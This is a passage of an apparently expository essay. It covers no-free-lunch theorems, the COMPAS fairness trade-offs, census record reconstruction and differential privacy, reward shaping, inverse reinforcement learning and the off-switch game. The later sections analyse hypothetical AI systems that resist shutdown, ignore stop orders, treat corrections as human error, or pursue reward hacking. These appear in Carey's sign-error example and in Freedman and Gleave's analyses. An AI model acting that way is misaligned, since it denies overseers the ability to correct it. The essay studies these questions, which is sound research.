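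Dembski's argument would fail even if every genome had a fixed fitness. The theorem averages over all possible ways of assigning fitness to genomes, and in nearly all of these, similar genomes are no more alike in fitness than very different ones. A single mutation would then be about as harmful as replacing the whole genome with random letters. Each of us is born with dozens of new mutations, and most of us are fine. Real fitness landscapes are clearly unlike most of those the theorem averages over, and natural selection can improve fitness on them in small steps.

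Dembski later put more weight on a different question, namely why the landscape should be one on which evolution works. In 2005 he sent his critics a draft called "Searching Large Spaces: Displacement and the No Free Lunch Regress", which The Panda's Thumb's *Dembski and "No Free Lunch", Reprise* (2005) describes as an assertion, with mathematics, that he had been right all along. The regress begins with that question, which is reasonable but is about why nature has regularities at all. Dembski can use the theorem to show that such regularities are unlikely only if he assumes that nature drew its laws at random from all the possibilities.

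### Why one method can learn many things

Goldblum and colleagues argue that a spam filter and a program that recognises birds can share the same bias, despite their very different tasks, because most real problems have low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. By the same counting argument that limits file compression, almost no random string has a program much shorter than itself. They use this to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem: if the labels in a large enough dataset are random, no model of limited size can fit them appreciably better than guessing.

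They then show that real labels, unlike almost all random ones, can often be compressed. A trained network predicts most labels correctly, so one only has to store the network and corrections for its mistakes. On most of the data tables they tried, and on two standard image collections, this took much less space than listing the labels.

A more surprising experiment used networks designed for images, which are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, and turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column, so neighbouring pixels had no particular relation to each other. The networks still predicted new cases well, and a mathematical bound based only on how far the researchers could compress the trained networks accounted for most of this success.

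They also tested language models on number sequences. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence became more complicated. Larger versions of GPT-3 had a stronger preference for simple sequences than smaller versions did. Some of this preference is present before training. When the researchers gave GPT-2 random weights and had it generate strings of ten symbols, it produced repetitive strings far more often than chance would.

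These results are good evidence against the view that every kind of problem needs its own learning method. They don't refute Wolpert's theorem, because a preference for simplicity is also an inductive bias and would do badly in a world of complicated patterns. A short program also doesn't guarantee that a problem is easy for a given network. For example, a program to compute parity takes only a line or two, but the Mark 1 could never have learned to compute parity. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have a similar weakness. They do limited computation on each input, which prevents them from carrying out many simple algorithms.

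### Chollet's argument against an intelligence explosion

Some people expect that an AI slightly better than humans at designing AI would build a better one, which would build a better one still, and that this "intelligence explosion" would soon leave humans far behind. In November 2017 Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, published an essay arguing that this was implausible. One of his arguments was that the no-free-lunch theorem shows that general intelligence doesn't exist, since by that theorem "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". The quotation comes from *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published a few days later.

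The computer scientist Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by the essay and called the theorem trivial. MIRI replied more patiently, with the example of predicting the tosses of a coin that may be biased. If every sequence of tosses is equally likely, then even after a thousand heads in a row the next toss is still 50–50, and no method of prediction beats any other. But an old rule of Laplace's gives the probability of heads as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, which is about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. With enough tosses, the rule's estimate approaches the true bias of any coin. If the coin is fair, the estimate soon settles close to a half, so using the rule loses very little accuracy.

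A person can predict more sequences than Laplace's rule can. After seeing heads and tails alternate 16 times, most people would expect the pattern to continue, while the rule would still give each side a probability of about a half. So one method can be more general than another in practice, even though none beats chance across all possible sequences. The reply also points out that humans can work on the Moon, which evolution never prepared them for, because the same physical regularities hold there as on Earth.

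Chollet could correctly answer that this is still specialisation, only of a very broad kind, but then the theorem gives no reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. An AI could be better than people at science, engineering and everything else that anyone cares about, and the theorem would be satisfied if it did worse on patternless problems that nobody will ever need to solve. AISafety.info's introductory article *What are the no free lunch theorems* similarly stresses that the theorem holds only over the entire set of theoretically possible sequences.

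In 2026 people use the same language model to write software, translate documents and prove new mathematical theorems. Developers did not build a separate learning method for each task, as the theorem might have seemed to require. The models are not general in Chollet's sense, since they can't predict the tosses of a fair coin any better than people can, but they are useful across a wide range of work. Their usefulness doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will happen. Chollet had other arguments that don't rely on the theorem, including that intelligence depends on its environment and can't grow by itself like a "brain in jar". How quickly AI systems could improve their successors depends on how hard that research is and how much computing power and experimentation it needs, and an average over all possible problems contains no information about either.

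## Risk scores and census privacy: two theorems in public administration, 2003 to 2026

In many American courts, judges deciding on bail, parole or a sentence see a score for how likely the defendant is to commit another crime. The company Northpointe sold one of the best-known scores, COMPAS, which runs from 1 to 10 and draws on 137 questions, including some about education and employment. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reports that Northpointe refused to share its calculations. Outsiders could still compare the scores with what defendants later did.

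In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica did this for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Its article, ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, found that the score made mistakes about black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but that the mistakes were of different kinds. Among people who didn't reoffend within two years, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had scores of 5 or more, which ProPublica counted as high risk. Among people who did reoffend, the score had rated 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk. ("Reoffend" here means an arrest for a new crime, so these figures partly depend on whom the police arrest.)

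Northpointe replied that a high score meant about the same thing for both groups, since 63% of high-risk black defendants and 59% of high-risk white defendants reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended COMPAS in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, showing that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, a property called calibration.

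ProPublica's data did contain an error, which Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. It inflated the share of people who reoffended from 36.2% to 45.1%. This hardly affected the figures ProPublica had emphasised, because each is a percentage of either the people who reoffended or the people who didn't, and having too many reoffenders in the data makes little difference to such percentages.

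### An identity that links four rates

Within months, two groups of researchers had proved that the disagreement didn't depend on errors in anyone's arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used four rates, which we can calculate separately for each group of defendants:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The predictive value, PPV, is the share of high-risk people who reoffend.
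- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the score rates as low risk.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the score rates as high risk.

For any group and any cutoff between low and high risk,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

To see why, take a group of N people, of whom Np reoffend. The score rates Np(1 − FNR) of these reoffenders as high risk. For each reoffender rated high risk, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people rated high risk who don't reoffend. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by N(1 − p), the number of people who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

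Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a score has the same predictive value and false negative rate in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| High risk, reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| High risk, don't reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

Among people who won't reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as those in group B. We could lower group A's false positive rate to 10% and keep its predictive value at 60%, but we would have to rate only 125 people as high risk, 75 of whom reoffend. The score would then miss 85% of group A's reoffenders. As long as the base rates differ, no score can have the same false positive rate, predictive value and miss rate in both groups, unless it never produces a false positive.

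In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With these rates and the predictive values and false negative rates above, the identity gives false positive rates of 44% and 23%, almost exactly what ProPublica had found.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and people who did not reoffend have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

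If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. If reoffenders in the group average x and everyone else averages y, the group's average is px + (1 − p)y, which must equal p. When two groups have different base rates but the same x and y, the equation must hold for both values of p. This happens only when x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction.

### What the fairness theorems settled

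The theorems showed that ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that ProPublica's complaint was about the average scores of people who did and didn't reoffend, while COMPAS's defenders had shown that it was calibrated. After 2016 there was little point in either side recalculating its own figures to refute the other.

They didn't show which measure matters more, which probably depends on what a court does with the score. Suppose a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence. Chouldechova shows that the average difference in sentence between black and white defendants who won't reoffend is 12 months multiplied by the difference in false positive rates, or about two and a half months using ProPublica's figures. If a high-risk rating instead gets somebody a place on a drug treatment programme, false negatives may be the bigger concern.

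These results show that a score can't meet all of the fairness criteria at once, but people often summarise them as a proof that fairness is impossible. A court that cares most about error rates could still equalise them. With Broward's base rates, a score about as accurate as COMPAS could have a false negative rate of 35% and a false positive rate of 37% in both groups. Its predictive value would then be 65% for black defendants and 53% for white defendants. To equalise the error rates, the court would probably need a higher cutoff for black defendants than for white ones. Many people would consider that unfair, and it might be illegal, but these are moral and legal objections that don't follow from the theorems.

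The results are also a poor argument for going back to judges' intuition, because they apply to any way of sorting people into high and low risk. Kleinberg and colleagues state that this includes human decisions.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. How accurate prediction must be depends on the gap in base rates, which was 12 percentage points in Broward. For a calibrated score to keep the two groups' averages within one point of each other, both among reoffenders and among everyone else, reoffenders must score on average at least 92 points higher than everyone else on a 100-point scale. No tool for predicting crime is anywhere near this accurate. If we accept differences of six points between the groups, the minimum falls to 50 points, and if we accept 12, there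 is no minimum.

In 2017 Geoff Pleiss and colleagues showed that a calibrated score can equalise one of the two error rates, but that this may require withholding useful predictions from some people at random. Andrew Bell and colleagues argued in 2023 that the theorem had made people too pessimistic. They found that if we tolerate small differences between groups, many models have similar predictive values and error rates across them, even when base rates differ moderately. This seems right where outcomes are fairly predictable, but arrests over the next two years are hard to predict.

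### Recovering records from totals

US law forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that reveals an individual's answers, but its job is to publish statistics about small places. For a long time statistical agencies assumed that totals were much safer to publish than individual records. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that the records can be reconstructed from enough accurate totals.

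Suppose four people live on a street. Ann is a woman over 65 who rents, Beth is a younger woman who owns her home, Carl is a man over 65 who owns his, and Dan is a younger man who rents. An agency publishes counts of residents with a disability: two in total, one of the women, one of the over-65s, and both of the renters. Each count covers a group of at least two people. But if we add the counts for women, over-65s and renters, we count Ann three times and everyone else once. The sum is 4, and subtracting the total of 2 leaves 2, which is twice Ann's contribution. So Ann has a disability, which means Dan does too and Beth and Carl don't.

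An agency could try to prevent this by making the counts slightly wrong. Dinur and Nissim worked out how wrong they would need to be. Suppose each person has a secret that is either 0 or 1, and for every possible group of people the agency publishes a count of the 1s that is off by at most E. An attacker looks for any list of secrets whose counts are all within E of the published ones. Consider the people whose secret is 1 but who have a 0 on the attacker's list. The attacker's count for this group is zero, and the true count is the size of the group. Both are within E of the published count, so the group contains at most 2E people. The same limit applies to people whose secret is 0 but who have a 1 on the list, so the attacker is wrong about at most 4E people in total. If there are 1,000 people and every count is within 10, the attacker gets at least 960 right.

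This attack needs a count for every possible group, which is far too many to be practical. Dinur and Nissim also proved a version that needs only somewhat more than n counts, each for a random group. If the errors are much smaller than the square root of n, a standard optimisation method then recovers nearly all the secrets. To protect 10,000 people against this attack, an agency would need errors of around 100.

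The proof assumes that the attacker can get counts for whatever groups they like, or for random ones. The census instead publishes a fixed set of tables about age, sex, race and housing. For 2010 it published more than 150 billion figures about 309 million people, which makes reconstruction plausible, but somebody had to check whether it works on these tables.

### Differential privacy

In 2006 Nissim, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Adam Smith proposed a way of measuring how much a publication reveals about each person. A procedure for publishing statistics is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in only one person's record, every possible set of results is at most e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other. With a small ε, the results would look much the same whatever you had put on your form.

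For a single count, an agency can achieve this by adding random noise that makes an error of size x e^(εx) times less likely than no error. Changing one person's record changes the count by at most one, so it changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε. The average error is about 1/ε. If ε is 1, the published count is off by about one on average, and someone who thought it 50% likely that you have a disability can't be more than 73% sure after seeing it. If ε is 0.1, the errors are ten times as large and the limit is 52%.

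The values of ε for separate publications add up, so an agency can set a total and divide it among them. In 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on swapping records between neighbourhoods, a method that gave no comparable measure of how much protection remained after millions of tables were published.

Differential privacy doesn't stop people from using general facts to draw conclusions about you. If nearly everybody on your block is white, a stranger can guess that you are too, whether or not you filled in the census form.

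### The Bureau's attack on its own tables

John Abowd, then the Census Bureau's chief scientist, had a team try to reconstruct the individual records of the 2010 census from its published tables. The team produced a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of the 309 million people counted. Of these records, 46% matched the confidential originals exactly, and 71% matched when age could be off by one year.

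The team then tried to attach names by searching commercial databases for people of the same sex and age on the same block. This gave names to 138 million records, and 52 million of them, or 17% of the population, were correct. The commercial data were incomplete and often out of date. With names and addresses as good as the Bureau's own, the number of correct matches rose to 179 million, or 58% of the population.

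Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, who study population data at the University of Minnesota, objected in 2021 that this experiment had no control group. On a block with many residents, an invented person will often match somebody by chance. If 100 people are distributed at random over 80 ages and two sexes, an invented person has about a 47% chance of matching at least one of them on both. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated blocks of realistic sizes, filled them with random ages and sexes, and gave everybody the block's most common race and ethnicity. About 41% of their invented people matched a real one, compared with the Bureau's 46%. They concluded that the experiment hadn't shown a credible threat.

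In their fullest reply, in 2023, the Bureau's researchers pointed out that on 70% of blocks, where 97 million people live, the published tables are consistent with only one set of records. An attacker can tell which blocks these are without seeing any confidential data. The researchers then looked at people on these blocks whose race or ethnicity differed from that of most of their neighbours, and whose age and sex nobody else on the block shared. Guessing the most common race is always wrong for these people, but the reconstruction was right for 95% of them.

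This is a good answer to the claim that the matches were all luck. But it covers 3.4 million people, about 1% of the population, so the problem is much smaller than the figure of 179 million suggests. Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the overall match rate was poor evidence. Whether protecting that 1% justifies less accurate statistics depends on how strictly one reads the law and how much harm one expects from others learning their race.

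### The 2020 census and Alabama's lawsuit

The Bureau had decided by 2018 to use differential privacy for the 2020 census. It kept the states' total populations exact, added noise to counts for smaller areas, and adjusted the results so that no count was negative and block counts added up to the county and state totals.

Early test files alarmed people who use census data to draw voting districts, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Bureau from using the method. A three-judge court refused to intervene that June, the state later dropped the case, and states across the country drew their districts with the noisy data.

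The Bureau had meanwhile responded to complaints about accuracy by adding less noise. The total ε for data about people rose from 4 in the first test files, in 2019, to 17.14 in the final redistricting data. Since e^17.14 is about 28 million, the formal guarantee at that level allows an attacker to go from 50% to more than 99.9999% sure of something about you. The actual protection is probably much better, because the Bureau divided the total among many tables and levels of geography, and few attackers could fully exploit all of them. But that is a judgement about likely attacks, much like those the Bureau used to make about swapping. Saying that mathematics guarantees the privacy of the 2020 census, without giving the value of ε, is an overreading.

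### A clearer choice and a new procedure

Few courts, if any, seem to have changed their practice because of the fairness theorems. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in July 2016, before either paper appeared, that judges could consider COMPAS scores if they also received written warnings about them. The theorems did change the research, because anyone who calls a score fair now has to specify in what sense.

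Dinur and Nissim's theorem had a much more direct effect. Abowd and his colleagues gave it as a reason for replacing the Bureau's old methods, which is stronger evidence of influence than citations alone. I think the effect was more direct mainly because the Bureau already had a legal duty to keep answers confidential, so it had to respond to a proof that its tables might reveal them, and because differential privacy offered a replacement.

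 No law told the courts which measure of fairness to use, so they could read the theorems and carry on as before.

### The 2026 ban on noise

In 2025 the Bureau was planning to use similar methods for the 2030 census. A working group had compared ten ways of protecting the counts, including rounding, swapping and withholding tables. The Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* reported that the method chosen for block populations was noise with a formal privacy guarantee.

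The Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, overruled this on 4 June 2026. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), bans "noise infusion" from all the Bureau's statistical products. The Bureau must instead make its statistics less detailed, for example by rounding or combining groups, and may withhold them only as a last resort. The order took effect immediately and without public comment, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban covers record swapping and synthetic data as well as differential privacy, but not statistics that are already public, such as those from 2020.

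The department's reason was that noise had undermined confidence in its statistics. But Dinur and Nissim's theorem depends on the size of the errors, not on whether they come from random noise or rounding. If an agency took a population of 1,000 people and rounded the count for every possible group within it to the nearest 10, each count would be within 5 of the truth, and an attacker could still get all but 20 people right. The Bureau publishes far fewer counts than that, so rounding would protect people better in practice than in this example. The privacy researcher Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau still has to publish either fewer figures or less accurate ones.

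Small places will probably lose the most. Abowd told Michigan Public that the 2030 redistricting data would need a complete redesign, and that most mapmakers would probably find the result unusable. Accounts conflict over what the Bureau's leaders said at a conference in August 2026. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, relying on attendees' notes, reported that the Bureau would stop publishing entire data sets. Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reported that the Bureau wasn't discontinuing any data products.

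A Florida lawsuit over the 2020 census also originally challenged differential privacy. Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* records that a court dismissed the suit in February 2026 because it was filed too late, and dismissed a new version in July because the plaintiffs lacked standing. The appeal to the Supreme Court concerns a different method, which the Bureau used to fill in missing answers.

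The Census Bureau plans to release sample data in mid-2027 so that people can comment on its new methods before 2030. A new president could also revoke the order before then.

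## Inferring goals from behaviour: theorems on reward learning, 1999 to 2026

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated cyclist to ride to a distant goal. To speed up learning, they added a small reward for getting closer. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on each approach and losing nothing when it turned away.

Designers often add rewards for progress, because an agent rewarded only at the end may take a long time to succeed even once. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved which extra rewards a designer can safely add.

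### Rewards for progress

The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be a guess at how close the state is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step the agent waits for it.

Suppose a corridor has three states: start, middle and goal. Reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the task. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, walking straight there has a discounted value of 9, because the reward comes on the second step. One designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. Another sets potentials of −2 at the start, −1 in the middle and 0 at the goal. With these potentials, the first step earns an extra 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, the second earns an extra 1, and going back from the middle to the start loses 0.8.

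| Behaviour | No extra reward | 3 per step towards the goal | Potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 9 | 14.7 | 11 |
| Walk back and forth for ever | 0 | 15.8 | 2 |
| Wait at the start for ever | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With the flat bonus, walking back and forth is better than reaching the goal. With the potentials, everything is worth exactly 2 more than before, so the best behaviour is the same.

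This works because the potentials cancel. Arriving at a state adds γ times its potential, and leaving it one step later subtracts the same amount. Only −Φ of the starting state is left, and the agent can't change where it started. A loop can still earn extra reward, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the explanation, sometimes given for the theorem, that it can't. Each round trip in the corridor earns a little, but over time these gains add up to the same 2 that the agent would get for standing still.

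Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that no other kind of change is safe in every environment except rescaling the whole reward. Other bonuses may do no harm, but a designer who uses one needs to know something about the environment.

The guarantee holds however bad the potentials are, which is useful now that designers get them from AI models. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets them from a model that interprets images. If the model misjudges how close the agent is to its goal, learning may be slower, but the best behaviour doesn't change. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that Text2Reward and Eureka, two well-known methods in which a language model writes the reward, don't use the potential form, so the model's mistakes can change the best behaviour. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026)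 uses the theorem to explain why its own rewards, which may include penalties for stagnation, don't have this guarantee.

The theorem clearly shaped methods here, and designers can apply it with some confidence because they write the extra reward themselves and can make it fit the formula. Its benefits are limited, though. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard learning methods, potentials have the same effect as starting the agent with better estimates of how good each state is. They also preserve any flaw in the original reward, so they don't prevent reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the designer wanted.

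The conditions are easy to get wrong. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to convert any extra reward into potential form, but according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), later researchers showed that the conversion can change the best behaviour. The final state of a task must also have a potential of zero, or the last term doesn't cancel. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) trains language models with a score for the quality of their reasoning, and cites the 1999 theorem as a reason this leaves the best policy unchanged. But over a complete answer, the extra reward equals the finished answer's score, which varies between answers. The theorem doesn't cover this case, so the guarantee would need another argument.

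*SHAPE* (2026), another method for training language models to reason, varies the discount factor with length to discourage long-winded answers. The classical proof assumes a constant discount factor. These researchers seem to have used the theorem mainly as a source of ideas.

### Many goals for the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. The shaping theorem already implies that this has no unique answer. Someone who walks straight down the corridor could have either the reward in the table's first column or the one in its last. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it.

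They went on to give three algorithms for choosing a reward from this set, so the ambiguity didn't stop the research. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) then proved that their algorithm gets close to the expert's performance even if it never recovers the expert's reward. Suppose a driver cares about some weighted combination of speed, lane position and distance from other cars. A program that matches the driver's averages on all three will do equally well by the driver's own standards, whatever the weights are.

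The problem returns when people want to know the reward itself, for example to find out what RLHF has taught a language model to pursue. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to narrow the set of possible rewards by giving special attention to failures. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write candidate rewards as code that people can read and check. Neither approach identifies a unique reward, but a person who reads the code can reject a reward that makes no sense even though it fits the data.

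### Goals and errors

So far the person has been good at getting what they want. Real people make mistakes, and an observer has to work out which of their actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person's behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and contains all the person's biases and blunders. Suppose Ann plays chess and usually loses. All of these explanations fit every move she makes:

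| What Ann wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To win | Sensibly, but she overlooks threats |
| To lose | She does what she would do if she wanted to win |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | She makes these moves whatever she wants |

Watching more games won't help us tell the explanations apart, because they predict the same moves in every position. For any behaviour and any reward, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward.

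Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length, and proved that it doesn't help here. Take the simplest pair of reward and planner that fits Ann's behaviour. Running the planner on the reward produces her moves, and a few more lines of code turn those moves into the third explanation. The third explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one, and the same goes for the last two. As for the second, we can get it from the first by adding two minus signs. (All this assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short.)

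They also argue that the explanation we would accept is much more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to describe Ann's errors in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. The claim about complexity seems likely, but they present it as a conjecture. If it is right, a machine that looks for the simplest explanation will choose a silly one over the one we would accept.

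Concluding from this that machines can't learn what people want would be an overreading. People work out each other's goals all the time and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they haven't learned from observation alone. Designers can build such assumptions into a machine. RLHF, for example, already assumes that people tend to pick the answers they prefer. Ann could tell the machine that she wants to win, but this helps only if it assumes that people usually mean what they say.

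As with Wolpert's theorem, the learner needs an inductive bias, but here a bias towards simplicity isn't enough. The result has been more useful in arguments about alignment than in building systems, since it doesn't show which assumptions to use.

### What each kind of data reveals

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much about a person's goals remains unknown once we assume how their actions depend on those goals. They did this for several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply of each.

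| Data | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| Every best action in every state | Anything that doesn't affect which actions are best |
| Actions of a person who errs less when more is at stake | The potentials, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
| Comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, with errors | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| The same comparisons without errors | Also the scale, and in some environments much more |

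We can learn more about a person's preferences from comparisons that contain errors than from comparisons that don't. In the usual model, the chance that a person picks the better option depends on how much better it is. They pick it 73% of the time if the gap in reward is 1 and 88% of the time if the gap is 2, so we can infer the size of the gap from how often they err. If a person always ranks A above B above C, we learn only the order, and can't tell whether they would rather have B for certain or an even chance of A or C.

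This result is encouraging for RLHF, which uses comparisons with errors, only if people make errors in exactly the way the model assumes. Skalse and colleagues stress that real data are unlikely to fit such assumptions perfectly. If people get one kind of question wrong because it is confusing, the model will treat the options as nearly equal in value.

The remaining ambiguity is often harmless. If the same actions are best under several rewards, a designer who only wants to know what to do doesn't need to know which reward is right. Every kind of data in the table is good enough for choosing actions, except error-free comparisons when the results of actions are partly random.

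This holds only if the machine stays in the environment where it learned. Suppose a delivery robot learns from a courier who sometimes takes a short cut, arriving early half the time and late the other half. Arriving early is worth 4 and arriving late −2, an average of 1. A learned reward of −10 for early and 12 for late also averages 1, so it fits the courier's choices equally well. In a city where the short cut gets the robot there early 90% of the time, the true average is 3.4 but the learned one is −7.8, so the robot will avoid a route it should take.

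Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward learned in one environment can be arbitrarily wrong in another. Whatever value one chooses for an action whose results have different probabilities in the new environment, some reward that fits the old data perfectly gives the action that value. This is a worst-case theorem, and a sensible learning method might never pick such a strange reward. But it implies that when a learned reward does work in a new environment, the success is partly due to the method's inductive bias. The theorem covers only data from behaviour, such as the first two rows of the table, and rewards that depend on an action's result.

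### The off-switch game

A machine may accept correction because it is uncertain what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved a result of this kind for a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows U. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person but has only probabilities for U.

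Suppose the action's value, U, is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot defers, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. In general, deferring gives the robot the larger of U and 0 in each case, while deciding for itself gives it the larger of 0 and the average of U, written E[U]. So E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0), and deferring is strictly better whenever U could be either positive or negative.

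The gain from deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9. If the person sometimes makes the wrong decision, then with these payoffs deferring is better than acting only when the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. The person's error rate must be below 40% in the first case and below 1% in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a similar trade-off, and gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler turn it off. Designers can't avoid the trade-off by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be useless.

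A rational person can also be wrong because they lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops the assumption that people know everything the AI knows. That assumption is least plausible for the advanced systems people worry about most.

### Carey's objection and the reply

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that the result depends on the machine having a correct model of what people might want. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games, such as the off-switch game, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows.) In one of Carey's games, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. In one machine out of ten, a programmer's sign error turns the −50 into +54.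 That machine takes the risky action and ignores an order to stop, because it calculates that the action is worth at least 2 whatever the person wants. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of games. Averaged over all games, that is a loss of 2.5, more than the other games could make up.

If the machine has to obey a shutdown order, the person can do better by asking for the safe action and shutting down any machine that does something else, which earns them 0.9 on average. This fails if the machine can avoid the situation in which it would receive the order. Carey therefore wanted a small, separately verified shutdown module and a machine that has no reason to remove it.

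Adam Gleave replied to this in comments on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post he wrote with Rachel Freedman. He argued that any method can fail if somebody implements it wrongly, and that as far as he knew, the people who proved the theorem never believed it covered Carey's case. Their paper left errors in the machine's model to future work. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but not of relying on it for safety. People need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong, so it should depend on as little of the rest of the system as possible.

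Freedman and Gleave found further problems. If the game lasts 100 rounds and the person rejects the first proposal by telling the robot to shut down, the robot does better to stay on and propose something else. Letting the person answer "wait" removes this incentive. If asking questions takes time, the robot will sometimes act without asking, which most of us would want for a chore such as washing up. These failures are milder than those Carey described, because in Freedman and Gleave's examples the robot usually pauses or looks for more information and rarely goes ahead with an action that the person has rejected.

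Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions whether a machine would always prefer to have the information that deferring provides. A machine may prefer to avoid information if it gives extra weight to the worst case, or if it isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly. The second condition applies to any real machine, because exact updating is too hard to compute in general. But that condition guarantees only that the machine should refuse information in at least one situation, and such situations could be rare.

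A more worrying possibility is that the machine learns everything it can about a person and then has no reason to defer. This may be fine if it has learned the person's goals correctly. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests how it could be confidently wrong, because a machine that has mistaken a person's goals for errors can interpret an order to stop as another error.

### Assistance games as a method

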